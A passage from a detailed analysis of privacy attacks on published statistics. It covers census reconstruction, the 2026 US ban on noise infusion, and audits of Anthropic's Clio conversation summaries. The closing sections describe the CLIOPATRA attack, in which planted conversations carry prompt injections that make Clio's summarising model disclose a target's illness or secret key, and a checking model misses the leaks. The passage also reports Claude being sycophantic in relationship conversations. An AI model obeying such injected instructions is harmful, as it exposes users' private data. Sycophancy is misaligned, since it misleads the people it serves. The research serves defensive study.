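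The 308,880 solutions differ only in the 13 men's exact ages. Each man's block, race, ethnicity and age band are the same in every solution. An attacker who matches on the age band doesn't need to know which of them is 26. Each of 26 blocks in the tract has only one man aged 25 to 29, so an attacker with an accurate list can tell which record is his despite the number of solutions.

The objection is stronger for people who share a sex and age band with a neighbour. One block in Muralidhar's example has ten men aged 25 to 29, four white and non-Hispanic, four black and non-Hispanic, and two Hispanic. The tables don't reveal which man belongs to which group. Abowd and colleagues' results show the same limit. On blocks with only one solution, the attack was right for 95% of the unusual residents who were alone in their sex and age band. For those who shared a band, the rate calculated from their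 figures is about 46%, which is still roughly three times as good as the proportional guess.

### Is reconstruction the same as re-identification?

Muralidhar and Domingo-Ferrer (2023) point out in *Database Reconstruction Is Not So Easy and Is Different from Reidentification* that Dinur and Nissim's theory concerns noise added to answers, whereas the Bureau altered the records by swapping and then counted them exactly. An attacker can therefore recover only the swapped records, which does no harm if swapping has protected the people at risk.

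This is correct, but the Bureau was able to check whether swapping protected those people. Abowd and colleagues compared their inferences with the answers people gave before swapping. Among the 3.4 million unusual residents, swapping prevented a match for about 28%. When the attack found a match, it was nearly always right.

Muralidhar and Domingo-Ferrer also distinguish reconstruction from re-identification, which means linking a record to a named person. Suppose ten men on a block are all 44, white and non-Hispanic. An attacker with their names would get everyone's race right, but could not tell which record belonged to which man. If the records also gave each man's place in his household, and all ten places differed, the attacker would have only a one in ten chance of matching a given man to his record.

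If any one of the ten men's answers were left out, the other nine would still reveal his race, so by the leave-one-out comparison the attacker has not learned it from his own answer. The critics are therefore right to exclude such cases. The confusion they warn about does occur. *Equitable differential privacy*, for example, presents the Bureau's 46% as the share of the population that the Bureau re-identified, although that figure counts reconstructed records that had no names. But the distinction does not help someone who is the only woman aged 30 to 34 on her block, because only one record can be hers.

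The two sides disagree less about how hard reconstruction is than the title of the critics' paper suggests. Sánchez, Jebreel and colleagues (2023), including Muralidhar and Domingo-Ferrer, show in *An Examination of the Alleged Privacy Threats of Confidence-Ranked Reconstruction* that subtraction alone can recover a whole tract's swapped records. For example, the tables for one Alabama tract list nine white boys under the age of one, seven of them non-Hispanic, so the other two are Hispanic. The paper notes that people could have done this 50 or even 100 years ago. Muralidhar and Domingo-Ferrer likewise accept that exact counts for very small areas make reconstruction easy, and argue that the size of the area matters more than the method of protection.

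The critics can also point out that, according to *It's None of Their Damn Business*, a history of census privacy, there is no documented case of an outsider using census data to reveal a particular person's answers. As with the attacks on genetic data, though, a lack of known cases is only weak evidence of safety.

### Ranking the guesses by confidence

The Bureau's solver took the first solution it found. In *Confidence-Ranked Reconstruction of Census Microdata from Published Statistics*, Dick, Dwork and colleagues (2022) instead made many reconstructions and used the differences between them.

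1. Their program starts with a random list of people.
2. It adjusts the list until the list's statistics are as close as possible to the published ones.
3. It repeats this 100 times from different starting points.
4. It ranks each kind of record by how often it appears across the 100 lists.

If the published counts force a record to exist, it should keep reappearing when the reconstruction is repeated, while a record that appeared by chance should not. Dick and colleagues tested this on one tract from each state and on 300 blocks, using an ordinary desktop computer. Because the true records are confidential, they used artificial records that the Bureau had designed to resemble the real ones.

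To test whether the published counts helped the attack, the researchers compared it with lists of people drawn from the whole country and from the same state, county and tract. In the tract test that ignored people's blocks, more than 90% of the attack's guesses were correct until the number of guesses reached about half the number of distinct records. The attack beat every list except the one from the same tract, which was unrealistically good because it consisted of half the tract's own records. When the attack started from that list instead of a random one, it beat the list too.

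Dick and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can use their ranking only to decide which guesses to try first, not to work out how likely each guess is to be correct.

Sánchez and colleagues reran the experiments and found a more serious problem: the top-ranked records were the ones the most people shared, sometimes hundreds of people on one block. Unusual records, which are the most dangerous to expose, tended to be far down the list among many false ones. Of the records that appeared only once across the 100 reconstructions, at most 0.2% belonged to exactly one person in the data.

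Dick and colleagues replied that sharing a record with others doesn't protect anyone. Suppose a dataset has identical records for two married men, both 46 and of the same race and education. An attacker who recovers the record learns both men's income and citizenship without knowing which record is whose. Sánchez and colleagues answered that the attacker would also have to rule out similar men with different incomes and sift through many false reconstructions.

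The reply is right that people can lose privacy without anyone linking them to a particular row. But if hundreds of people on a block share a record, removing one of them would hardly change the record's place in the ranking, so recovering it reveals almost nothing about that person's own answers. The comparison lists show that the attack learned something about this tract rather than about tracts in general, but they don't show that it learned something about any one resident. The experiments are therefore weaker evidence of individual leakage than the Bureau's results for unusual residents.

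Dick and colleagues' other experiments may be more worrying for companies, whose records usually have more than five attributes. The researchers used survey records with 16 to 21 attributes, including income, disability and citizenship, and published only counts that combined two or three attributes. More than 80% of the attack's guesses were correct even at the bottom of the ranking they tested, and the attack beat the strongest comparison list without any head start. With so many attributes, fewer people are likely to have identical records.

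### Subsidised households over their occupancy limits

Some tenants in subsidised housing fear eviction if the authorities find out how many people live with them. The US housing department suggests allowing at least two people per bedroom, and property managers may write a limit into the lease. Some people leave children off their census forms because they fear reprisals from landlords or government agencies. In *Quantifying Privacy Risks of Public Statistics to Residents of Subsidized Housing*, Steed, Qing and Wu (2024) investigated whether public statistics could expose these households.

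They combined the 2010 census tables, which show how many households of each size live on a block, with housing department statistics on the number of bedrooms in subsidised homes. Suppose all 20 households on a block are subsidised, six of the homes have three or more bedrooms, and seven of the households have at least five people. At least one of those seven must live in a home with two bedrooms or fewer, which violates the limit of four people for such homes. If one of the seven had five people but left a child off the census form, the tables would show only six large households and there would be no proof of a violation.

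For more complicated blocks, Steed and colleagues used a solver to look for an arrangement that fits all the statistics without any household going over its limit. If none exists, at least one household on the block must be over. This was the case for 1,004 of the 10,224 blocks they examined, 62 of which had fewer than 15 subsidised households. They also found 170 households over the limit that were each the only one on their block with their combination of size, number of bedrooms, presence of a child, and whether the householder was white and non-Hispanic. They did not try to identify any of these households.

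Some of the 1,004 blocks may be false alarms. The Bureau estimates that 3.7% of the renters it counted in 2010 were mistaken duplicates, and some subsidised homes may have been matched to the wrong block. Steed and colleagues also accept that a landlord might find it easier to use security cameras.

To measure how often the attack is right, they simulated a population in which they knew who was over the limit. They also tested two kinds of protection for the census tables.

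| Protection | Blocks flagged | Flagged blocks with a real violation | Blocks with violations that the attack found |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,391 | 100% | 52% |
| Swapping 10% of households | 1,532 | 98% | 33% |
| Noise similar to the 2020 method | 6,703 | 56% | 84% |

Swapping hid some of the violations but barely reduced the attacker's confidence in the rest. One likely reason is that it exchanges households of the same size, so each block keeps the same number of large households. With the added noise, the attack flagged two thirds of all blocks, and 56% of those flags were correct, compared with 45% for blocks picked at random.

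## The dispute over how to protect census tables

US law (13 U.S.C. § 9) forbids the Census Bureau to publish anything from which a reader could identify the data that a particular person or business supplied. The law doesn't specify a method. The Bureau swapped households' records in the censuses from 1990 to 2010 and added differentially private noise in the 2020 census. The government banned both methods in June 2026.

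### One small table, protected four ways

Suppose a town has three blocks, and the Bureau wants to publish how many same-sex couples live on each.

| | True count | Coarsening | Suppression | Swapping | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North block | 1 | 0 | withheld | 0 | 3 |
| Middle block | 6 | 5 | withheld | 6 | 4 |
| South block | 8 | 10 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| Whole town | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 14 |

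Coarsening means publishing less detail. Here the Bureau rounds every count to the nearest five, but it could also merge blocks or report ranges. The 0 for the north block hides the couple there, because it could stand for 0, 1 or 2. But a neighbour who knows of two couples on a block and wonders about one more household can still get the answer from the published figure, since two rounds to 0 and three rounds to 5. Rounding errors can also add up. If a hundred blocks have one couple each, every block shows 0, and a mapmaker who adds them together gets a total of 0 instead of 100.

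Suppression means withholding figures. Withholding only the north block's figure would be useless, because readers could subtract the other two blocks from the total (15 − 6 − 8 = 1). The Bureau therefore has to withhold a second block's figure, so that readers learn only that the two blocks have seven couples between them. The figures it publishes are exact, but it publishes no figure for two of the three blocks.

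Swapping exchanges the couple on the north block with a similar household on the south block. The town's total stays correct, but some local figures become wrong, so nobody who sees a 1 in such a table can be sure that the couple lives there. The Bureau also kept its swapping rate secret, so researchers couldn't allow for the errors. And because swapping left most records unchanged, the Bureau's attack on its own 2010 tables still succeeded against many people.

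Differentially private noise, here with a typical error of about 2, limits what even a well-informed neighbour can learn about any one household. The Bureau can publish the size of the noise, and the errors tend to cancel when counts are added together. For the hundred blocks with one couple each, the noisy counts would add up to 100, give or take about 28. But individual figures can look absurd. Here the noise has added two couples to the north block, and the blocks add up to 16 in a town of 14.

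### The 2020 system

The Bureau's 2020 system, called TopDown, removes contradictions of this sort.

1. It counts people with each combination of characteristics in the whole country and in every state, county, tract, block group and block.
2. It adds noise to the counts at each level.
3. Starting with the country and working down, it looks for whole numbers, none of them negative, that are close to the noisy counts and add up to the level above.

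The Bureau kept a few figures exact: the total population of each state, the number of housing units on each block, and the number of group quarters of each type (such as prisons and student dormitories) on each block. The file that states use to draw voting districts had an epsilon of 19.61, made up of 17.14 for data on people and 2.47 for data on housing units.

An epsilon of 17.14 is almost worthless as a formal guarantee, since it allows one person's data to make an outcome about 28 million times more likely. But the Bureau spread this budget over many statistics at six geographic levels, so a single figure reveals far less. The Bureau's own test is better evidence for the system, because the system prevented most of the correct inferences about the most exposed residents.

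The third step adds its own errors. If noise turns a count of 1 into −2, the system has to raise it to at least 0 and then lower other counts to keep the total right. This tends to inflate the counts for small groups and reduce those for large ones.

*The use of differential privacy for census data and its impact on redistricting* (Kenny, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared the published 2010 figures with versions the Bureau had put through the new system. It found that the new versions systematically undercounted precincts with a mixture of races or of party supporters, and concluded that districts drawn from such data would probably violate the courts' current standard for equal populations. It also found that the noise did not prevent accurate predictions of a person's race. That last finding is weak evidence against the system, because such predictions rely mainly on names and neighbours,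 not on the person's own answers.

The criticism about undercounts is more serious. The Bureau had already applied swapping to the 2010 figures that Kenny and colleagues used as their standard, so those figures weren't a perfect record of race either. But swapping had not changed any block's total population, so the errors in those totals were new. The Bureau responded to criticism of its test data by raising epsilon from 12.2 in April 2021 to 19.61 in June, which reduced the noise. It also advised people to combine blocks instead of relying on the figures for a single one.

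Alabama had already sued to stop the Bureau from using the new method, and the Bureau used Abowd's court papers about the reconstruction attack in its defence. A three-judge court refused to block the method in June 2021. Alabama later dropped the case, and states across the country used the noisy data to draw their districts, according to Michigan Public's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026).

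In *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products*, the privacy consultant Damien Desfontaines accepts that the 2020 figures were less accurate than those from 2010. He adds that the errors were also much more visible, so demographers could no longer ignore them. He says the Bureau chose differential privacy because it damaged the statistics less than any other method that stopped the reconstruction attack.

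### The order of June 4, 2026

In June 2026 the Department of Commerce, which oversees the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis, issued an order ranking the methods the two agencies may use. *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (DAO 216-26, 2026) makes coarsening the preferred method for every product. It allows suppression only as a last resort, when the law prohibits coarsening or when coarsening would largely defeat a product's accuracy or usefulness. It bans noise infusion, which "shall not be used for any statistical product". The order took effect immediately. It also states that it does not override any other law, so the confidentiality rule in 13 U.S.C. § 9 still applies in full.

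The order defines noise infusion as adding random values to a dataset, which left it unclear whether the ban covered swapping. The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) counts both swapping and synthetic data as noise infusion, so the Bureau can't return to its 2010 method. Tables it has already published are unaffected, and its researchers may still use noise in papers that carry a disclaimer.

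According to Jarosz, Lee and Dick (2026), in *How Will Methodology Restrictions Affect Demographic and Economic Data?*, Bureau officials told a statistics conference in August that the Bureau is still allowed to use random subsamples and probabilistic rounding. With probabilistic rounding, a count of 6 becomes 5 four times out of five and 10 the rest of the time, so it is right on average. This would fix the problem of the hundred blocks, because the errors would cancel. But it wouldn't always help against the neighbour, because somebody who knows of five couples on a block and sees a published figure of 10 learns that there is at least one more.

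### The case for unaltered figures

Supporters of the order argue that the public should get accurate numbers they can trust. The Census Bureau describes concerns that noise made its statistics less accurate and less trustworthy. A Commerce Department spokesperson told NPR that "indiscriminate use of noise infusion" had undermined confidence in the department's products, but gave no examples when asked. At the August conference, officials added that noise changes figures in ways hard to explain to the people who use them.

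A commenter on *An American privacy emergency* (Dwork, 2026), a blog post opposing the order, noted that the 2020 census reports 17 Native Americans in Kiryas Joel, a village of Hasidic Jews in New York. The commenter doubted that they exist but couldn't tell whether the number came from noise, a mistake on a form or real residents, whereas a blank cell would at least not have misled anyone.

The economist Nathan Goldschlag, who worked at the Bureau for nearly 17 years, opposes the ban. But in EIG's *A new threat to economic data*, he agrees with the ban's supporters that statistical agencies are often too reluctant to release data. In 2022, for example, the Bureau announced that it would round the wages in a public file of survey records and more than double the minimum population an area needed to avoid suppression. It backed down after users objected. This example supports the order's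 aim better than its method, because the Bureau's plan relied on rounding and suppression, the two approaches the order requires.

Coarsening doesn't give people the true number either. A published 5 that means "between 3 and 7" is easier to explain than a noisy 5, but it isn't necessarily closer to the true count. An exact county total doesn't show how many people live in one of the county's villages.

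### Five totals and four firms

Dwork's post, which Abowd and five other researchers also signed, argues that coarsening can fail to protect confidentiality even when an agency applies it carefully. Its example builds on one of Goldschlag's about County Business Patterns, a set of statistics on local employers. A county has two towns, North Bend and South Bend, each with one brewery and one bottling company. The North Bend brewery and the South Bend bottler are publicly owned. Each firm's employee count is confidential, so the Bureau publishes only totals that cover two firms. With invented numbers, the totals might look like this.

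| Total | Firms included | Employees |
|---|---|---|
| A: North Bend | North Bend brewery and bottler | 52 |
| B: South Bend | South Bend brewery and bottler | 43 |
| C: Brewing | Both breweries | 65 |
| D: Bottling | Both bottlers | 30 |
| E: Publicly owned | North Bend brewery, South Bend bottler | 58 |

C and E each consist of the North Bend brewery and one other firm, and B consists of those two other firms. So adding C and E and subtracting B gives twice the brewery's number of employees.

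(65 + 58 − 43) / 2 = 40

The attacker can then find the other firms' employee counts by subtraction, without inside knowledge of any firm. The North Bend bottler has 52 − 40 = 12 employees, the South Bend brewery has 65 − 40 = 25, and the South Bend bottler has 58 − 40 = 18. The same arithmetic exposed the phones in the federated learning example.

County Business Patterns has avoided this by multiplying each firm's employment by a random number before computing the totals. If the Bureau had changed the brewery's 40 to 43, the same calculation would produce 43, and nobody outside the Bureau would know how far off it was. In a county with many breweries, the changes mostly cancel, so the total stays close to the true figure.

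Dwork concludes that without noise, elementary calculations destroy confidentiality. The example doesn't quite prove that, because the order allows the Bureau to coarsen its figures further. If the Bureau left out the total for publicly owned firms, a reader could work out only that the brewery has between 23 and 51 employees. If it published all five totals but rounded each to the nearest ten, the range would be 38 to 46. (The lower limit comes from C + E − B and the upper limit from A + E − D.) A competitor might find that range almost as useful as the exact number.

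These repairs have drawbacks. Leaving out a table deprives everyone of the figures on publicly owned firms, and rounding makes all the totals less accurate. The Bureau would also have to check every new table against all those it has already published, and a real county has far more than five totals. So the example supports the claim that coarsening gives no assurance about what separate tables will reveal together, which is narrower than Dwork's claim. Differential privacy limits the total leak however someone combines the tables, as long as the publisher adds up their privacy budgets.

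### Was the order political?

Dwork and her co-signers believe that political rather than scientific interests drove the order. They point to the Center for Renewing America, a group founded by White House budget director Russell Vought, which had complained that differential privacy makes it impossible to find out individuals' citizenship status. 13 U.S.C. § 9 requires that published statistics not reveal such information about individuals. Bureau officials denied any political objective, according to Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss* (2026).

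The signers aren't neutral either. Abowd led the adoption of the 2020 system, and Dwork helped found the field of differential privacy. But anyone can check the brewery calculation, regardless of either side's motives.

Desfontaines overstates the problem for national statistics when he predicts that future releases will be either useless compared with past ones or extremely unsafe. The Bureau expects little change to most of its main economic indicators, which it already protects by suppression, and Dwork agrees in a post that the older methods work well for most such figures. Desfontaines's warning is more convincing for small places and small groups, where one person or firm can make up a large part of a total.

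### What the Bureau expects to lose

The Bureau acknowledges that coarsening and suppression can reduce the amount and detail of its data, particularly for small areas and groups. At the August conference, officials conceded that the ban would make it impossible to publish some data the Bureau has released before, according to attendees' notes seen by Talking Points Memo.

The files for drawing voting districts may change the most. Officials at the conference pointed out that the Bureau last published such a file without noise in 1980. Jarosz and colleagues report that the 1980 file had less detail on race, no count of people old enough to vote, and data on individual blocks only in some areas. Abowd told NPR that he was "pretty sure" most political mapmakers would find such coarsened data unusable. The Bureau plans to publish trial data in mid-2027 so that outsiders can judge its proposals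 for the 2030 census.

The first visible effect was a delay to the American Community Survey, a continuous survey that provides most local statistics on subjects such as income, housing and commuting. On August 4, the Census Bureau (2026) announced that it no longer had a release date for the survey's 2025 one-year estimates, because it was still looking for methods that complied with the order. In September, The Census Project (2026), a coalition of more than 800 organisations, urged the Commerce Secretary to help resolve the problem.

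The estimates the Bureau published on October 29 were the survey's first under the new policy (Census State Data Centers, 2026). This was a fairly easy test because the standard one-year tables cover only places with at least 65,000 people (Census Bureau, 2026).

The survey's five-year estimates, which also cover small towns and neighbourhoods, will be harder because the next set, for 2021 to 2025, will combine four years of answers already protected with noise and one year protected under the order. The first set entirely without noise will be the one ending in 2029.

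Each new set drops the oldest year and adds a new one, so two successive sets share four years of answers. Subtracting one set from the other (differencing) would largely cancel those four years along with their noise, leaving the difference between the newest year and the one dropped. The result wouldn't be exact, because the Bureau recalculates how much weight to give each answer and may round the published figures. But the noise in the older answers may protect the newest ones less than it appears to.

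### Attempts to reverse the order

Mather (2026) reports in *What Does "Coarsening" Look Like?* that several professional associations have called on the department to rescind the order. A new administration could also revoke it in 2029, shortly before the next census, but by then the Bureau would have spent years planning to protect its tables without adding noise.

America First Legal, a group co-founded by the White House adviser Stephen Miller, filed the main lawsuit in 2025. It challenged the use of differential privacy in the 2020 census and tried to force the Census Bureau to issue new results. A three-judge court ruled that the group had sued too late. The group then filed a new version of the case, which continues to challenge another of the Bureau's statistical techniques.

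*Trump officials revive a bid to alter the U.S. census* (Wang, 2026) reports that the administration has also proposed dropping the questions on race and ethnicity from the 2030 census, citing a "reduced need" for the information. Jarosz and colleagues write that leaked planning documents give the ban on noise as a reason. If the Bureau never asked about race, its tables could not reveal anybody's answer, but a civil rights advocate quoted by Wang points out that the government uses these answers to enforce civil rights law. Congress or a later administration could reverse this proposal as well.

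### Detail, accuracy and confidentiality

Officials at the August conference described a trade-off between detail, accuracy and confidentiality, and said that accuracy now comes first. They called the balance a policy question rather than a technical one. They are partly right, because mathematics can't settle how much a village's statistics are worth compared with the privacy of its residents. But the Data Foundation's *Department of Commerce's Order on Disclosure Avoidance* observes that a policy can aim for more than any method can deliver. Exact counts for tiny groups are unsafe to publish even if an order puts accuracy first.

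A company faces the same choice with its usage statistics. Suppose it has ten million customers and adds noise with a typical error of 2 to each count. That error is negligible in a count of all its customers, but if the company divides them into 500,000 groups of 20, the same error is a tenth of each group's size. It can merge the groups and lose detail, or accept the errors. If it publishes exact counts for every group, someone who knows the data of 19 people in a group can work out the twentieth person's.

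## Audits of and attacks on summaries of chatbot conversations

Anthropic's Clio (now Anthropic Insights) is the best-documented system for summarising chatbot conversations. Anthropic has published Clio's design, the instructions it gives its models, an internal audit and the outputs of three outside studies. Clio has no formal privacy guarantee, so the evidence about its safety comes from audits and attacks.

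### From a conversation to a description

WildChat, a public collection of a million chatbot conversations, includes one in which somebody asks how to make a father character for the game Minecraft. Tamkin and colleagues use this conversation to illustrate how Clio works.

1. A small model reads the conversation and answers a question about it, such as what the user wanted, in at most two sentences. Its instructions are to leave out proper nouns and anything that could identify a person. Here it wrote that the user wanted help creating a father character in a modified version of Minecraft.
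2. A program turns each answer into 768 numbers that represent its meaning, groups answers with similar numbers, and drops any group with too few conversations or accounts.
3. A larger model reads 50 random answers from each remaining group, and 50 from outside it for contrast. It then writes a name and a two-sentence description. The Minecraft conversation ended up in a group named "Assist with video game development, from coding to creative design".
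4. Another model rates how identifying each description is, from 1 (names a person) to 5 (entirely general). The system removes the worst ones.

Some questions have a fixed set of answers, such as low, medium or high frustration. The system counts these instead of describing them.

The first step kept the word "Minecraft" despite the instruction to leave out proper nouns. The error is harmless here, but it shows that a model follows its privacy instructions only most of the time, which is why Clio has several layers of protection.

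Tamkin and colleagues estimated in 2024 that running Clio on 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so a company could easily afford to run it every day.

Anthropic's help page *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* explains that the company uses a separate version of Clio to improve its safety systems, and that authorised staff can link its results to individual accounts. This version also skips the minimum group sizes and the final check, because it is meant to find people who break the rules. The privacy claims, and the attacks on them, concern the version that Anthropic uses for research.

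### What the descriptions are for

Some of this research informs the public. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations from one week. About 0.5% of US conversations were about elections or voting, and users asked Claude whom or what to vote for in only about 0.01%.

The Anthropic team that does much of this work also uses its findings to change Claude's behaviour, develop new tests and improve products, according to its web page, *Societal Impacts*. In one study, Anthropic sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 to see what personal guidance people ask for. In a quarter of the conversations about relationships, Claude was sycophantic, telling people what they wanted to hear. The researchers identified the situations in which this happened most and wrote artificial conversations based on them to train two new models. One of these,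 Opus 4.7, was sycophantic about relationships half as often as its predecessor.

That is one full turn of a learning loop.

### The 2024 audit

Tamkin and colleagues took a sample of 5,000 conversations and measured how much private information remained after each step. They had a model rate the text on the five-point scale, where a 1 or 2 means the text could identify a person, a small group or a particular organisation. About 10% of the raw conversations got a 1 or 2, as did 1.5% of the summaries. Almost all of the group descriptions got a 5, and the rest got a 4.

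This result depends on how accurate the model that gave the ratings is. Tamkin and colleagues tested it on 1,237 descriptions, and it correctly classed 98% of them as private or not. They had made the private ones by adding invented details, such as names and addresses, to harmless descriptions, so the test shows that the model can spot details of that kind. The scale also measures only how identifying a text is, not how sensitive. One example in the model's instructions gives a 5 to a discussion of a user's severe suicidal thoughts, which is reasonable as long as nobody can tell who the user is.

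The audit may also have covered few descriptions. If groups had about 100 conversations each, as in the paper's cost estimate, 5,000 conversations would make about 50 groups. Finding no problems in 50 descriptions is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 6%. Because the conversations came from ordinary users, the audit could detect only accidental leaks.

### Descriptions that quote their members

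*CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) tested a cruder system that describes each group of conversations by quoting typical messages from it. Mehta wrote a program to generate 3,000 conversations and plant made-up secrets, such as email addresses and phone numbers, in about 60% of them. The system sorted the conversations into 54 groups, 52 of which contained a secret. Its descriptions revealed a secret from 50 of those 52 groups (96%).

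Mehta then added two protections. The system published only groups with at least 25 conversations, and it blanked out anything that looked like an email address, a phone number, a postcode or one of the planted secrets. Nothing leaked, although only 32 groups were large enough to publish.

The blanking must have accounted for nearly all of the improvement. All but two of the groups with secrets had leaked in the first test, so at least 30 of the 32 large groups had leaked before the blanking. A minimum group size gives little protection if a group's description can repeat what one member wrote. The perfect score also makes the protection look better than it is, because Mehta told the blanking program what the planted secrets looked like.

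Clio summarises conversations instead of quoting them, so the 96% figure doesn't apply to it. But CanaryBench detects only exact copies of secrets, so it would miss a description that revealed someone's illness in different words.

### Planting conversations next to the target's

*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026), published in March 2026, describes an attack designed for Clio. The attacker wants to know which illness a particular person has discussed with Claude. They know the person's age and gender, at least one of the person's symptoms, and a list of illnesses the person might have. The attacker can also use Claude, like anybody else, and read the descriptions that Anthropic publishes.

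The attacker has conversations with Claude that resemble what the target probably wrote, so that Clio groups them with the target's conversation. If the minimum group size is 50 and 49 of the conversations are the attacker's, Clio keeps the group only if it contains one more person's conversation. The planted conversations also contain prompt injections, which are instructions that the models inside Clio may follow as if they came from Anthropic. Here they lead the model that writes the group's description to include any medical history it finds in the group.

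The minimum size fails because it counts conversations regardless of who wrote them. The attacker wrote 49 of the 50, so any illness in the description that those 49 don't mention must come from the fiftieth. Desfontaines, writing as Ted, notes in *Research highlight* that researchers have known for decades that minimum group sizes are vulnerable to people who add their own records. The 2024 paper on Clio discussed the risk of private details getting through several layers of protection, but not this attack.

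### How often the attack worked

Annamalai and colleagues ran a copy of Clio on their own computers instead of attacking Anthropic's live system. They mixed 1,000 real conversations from WildChat with one target's conversation and the planted ones, and did this for each of 100 targets. The targets were artificial, because attacking real people would have been unethical. A model wrote their conversations from invented patient records covering 47 illnesses.

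The attacker in these tests knew only one symptom. A model that guessed from the age, gender and symptom, without seeing any descriptions, got the illness right 22% of the time.

| Models running Clio | Targets grouped with the planted conversations | Illness found by a simple text search | Illness found with a language model's help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 89% | 71% | 81% |
| LLaMA | 52% | 37% | 42% |
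| Gemma | 46% | 37% | 44% |
| Claude | 43% | 34% | 39% |

Claude did best, perhaps because Anthropic wrote Clio's instructions for it. The 34% to 39% also includes many guesses, since the attacker guesses when no description matches the target. In a separate test, Annamalai and colleagues gave the guessing model an example of each illness, which raised its score to 36%. The text search then found 44% of illnesses with Claude models, so the attack's lead over guessing shrank from 12 percentage points to 8.

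A more cautious attacker answers only if a description matches the target and names an illness. With Claude models, this attacker answered for 17 of the 100 targets and was right about all of them. Guessing would have been right for about four of the 17. For the other 13, the attacker learned the illness only because the target had told Claude about it, so these count as leaks under the leave-one-out comparison.

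The abstract of *CLIOPATRA* reports success in "up to 65%" of cases, but that figure matches only the result for Qwen, where the cautious attacker answered for 65 targets and was right about 64. The equivalent figure for Claude is 17%.

### Why the other layers didn't stop it

The attack works only if the first summary names the illness, which Claude's summaries did for 49% of the targets. They also gave the gender for 53% and the age for 22%. It is debatable whether naming the illness broke the instructions, which list names, locations and phone numbers as examples of what to omit but don't mention illnesses. It would also be hard to summarise a question about meningitis without naming the disease. But Anthropic's 2026 list of privacy harms includes inferring that a particular person has a serious medical condition, so a successful attack of this kind is a leak by the company's standard.

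The final check did no better. Across the four families of models, Annamalai and colleagues collected 163 descriptions that revealed a target's illness. The checking model classed none of them as a privacy violation and gave more than half the top rating. Its written reasons were that the descriptions contained no names or places and that the symptoms were common.

That reasoning is right about a description on its own, since many 47-year-old men have breathing trouble and a history of lung cancer. But the attacker already has one man in mind and planted everything else in the group. The 98% score in the 2024 audit is consistent with this failure because that test used descriptions with obvious identifying details.

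Annamalai and colleagues also made a disguised version of the attack, in which the description looks like an unrelated request that happens to mention a disease. In tests with Claude models that gave the attacker five symptoms instead of one, the disguise cut the share of descriptions that mentioned the target's age, gender or symptoms from 100% to about 15%. The attacker could still answer for 25% of targets, compared with 26% without it. The disguise makes a human reviewer less likely to notice anything, although Annamalai and colleagues report no tests with human reviewers.

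The attack can also reveal information other than illnesses. In another test, the targets had asked for help building an app and included a secret access key. The attacker knew the type of app and the company's name, and obtained the key in 56% of cases with Claude models. This test favored the attacker, since every target had asked for the key to appear exactly as written.

Other companies' systems may be harder to attack in this way. According to Annamalai and colleagues, OpenAI sorts conversations into predefined categories and publishes only results that cover at least 100 users. That leaves no free text in which a planted instruction could reveal an illness. But an attacker with 99 accounts could bring a rare category up to the threshold. If OpenAI then published an exact count of 100, the attacker would learn that one other user was in that category. Annamalai and colleagues outline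 such attacks on systems at OpenAI, Microsoft and Google but have not tried them.

They recommend a formal guarantee instead of more layers of filtering. The cautious attacker got only 48% of its answers right with Claude models against Urania, a similar system with differential privacy, even at an epsilon of 25, which is a very weak guarantee.

### Larger studies

These tests used 1,000 conversations, far fewer than Anthropic uses. In a larger collection, more conversations resemble the target's, so the target's is less likely to be grouped with the planted ones. Annamalai and colleagues measured this with Claude models and an attacker who knew five symptoms.

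| Conversations in the study | Targets for whom the attacker could answer |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 26% |
| 10,000 | 8% |
| 100,000 | 2% |

The attacker's answers were all correct at every size. But at 100,000 conversations, 2% means about two people out of 100, too few to establish 100% precision. The figure is believable mainly because the attacker answers only after finding the illness in a description that matches the target. Guessing from five symptoms would have been right about half the time.

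Each tenfold increase in the number of conversations cut the attack's success rate to between a quarter and a third of its previous level. If that trend continued, an attack on a study of 250,000 conversations would succeed against a little over 1% of targets, and those people would have no way of knowing about it.

Real targets might be safer than these artificial ones. Every target's conversation stated the person's age, gender, symptoms and medical history, because Annamalai and colleagues told the model to include them. Many people who ask a chatbot about their health would leave some of that out. Claude Haiku 3, a model from 2024, wrote the first summaries, and a newer model might be better at ignoring planted instructions. Anthropic has said it plans to keep using its latest models in Clio.

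Before publishing, Annamalai and colleagues reported the attack to Anthropic. The company acknowledged the risk, questioned how feasible the attack was, and said it was exploring better filters and tighter restrictions on access to Clio.

### The pilot and its audit

In August 2026, Anthropic published the results of its pilot with Stanford, Oxford and METR. Each of the three studies used about 250,000 conversations from April and May. Anthropic's staff read every description before sharing it. They changed or removed between 1.8% and 3.3% of the groups in each study, including descriptions of how people had got around Claude's safeguards.

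Anthropic also gave the descriptions to privacy researchers at Imperial College London, who had two weeks to identify a user or cause any of the harms on the company's list. According to Anthropic, the researchers had $1,000 of credit for using Claude and could ask for more. They did not identify anybody or find any violation.

They did link one group to a popular open-source project, because many users of the project had sent Claude text containing the same distinctive phrases. This exposed no person or organisation. Even so, Anthropic plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users in a group and to make descriptions less likely to repeat distinctive phrases.

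The audit is better evidence than the one from 2024 because outsiders did the testing and were trying to break the system. It also tested the real outputs, whereas *CLIOPATRA* used a copy. But the testers saw only finished descriptions of conversations from months earlier. They could not plant conversations, so their failure to identify anyone doesn't show whether planting would work. A higher minimum would help against accidental leaks, but an attacker could plant more conversations in response.

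### Could anyone plant enough conversations?

Anthropic considered planting and concluded that it was possible but "far out of proportion to the reward". The company gives several reasons.

- It reveals the dates of a study only afterwards, so an attacker would not know when to plant conversations or what question the researchers were asking.
- The planted conversations would have to survive random sampling from a very large amount of traffic.
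- They would have to be similar enough to form a group above the minimum size.
- They would have to get past automated and human review.

The experiments weaken the last two reasons. Planted conversations formed groups with some targets, the automated check caught nothing, and the disguised version might fool a person. Anthropic's analysis also treats planting as a way to isolate the target in a small group and doesn't discuss planted instructions that make a model reveal what the target wrote.

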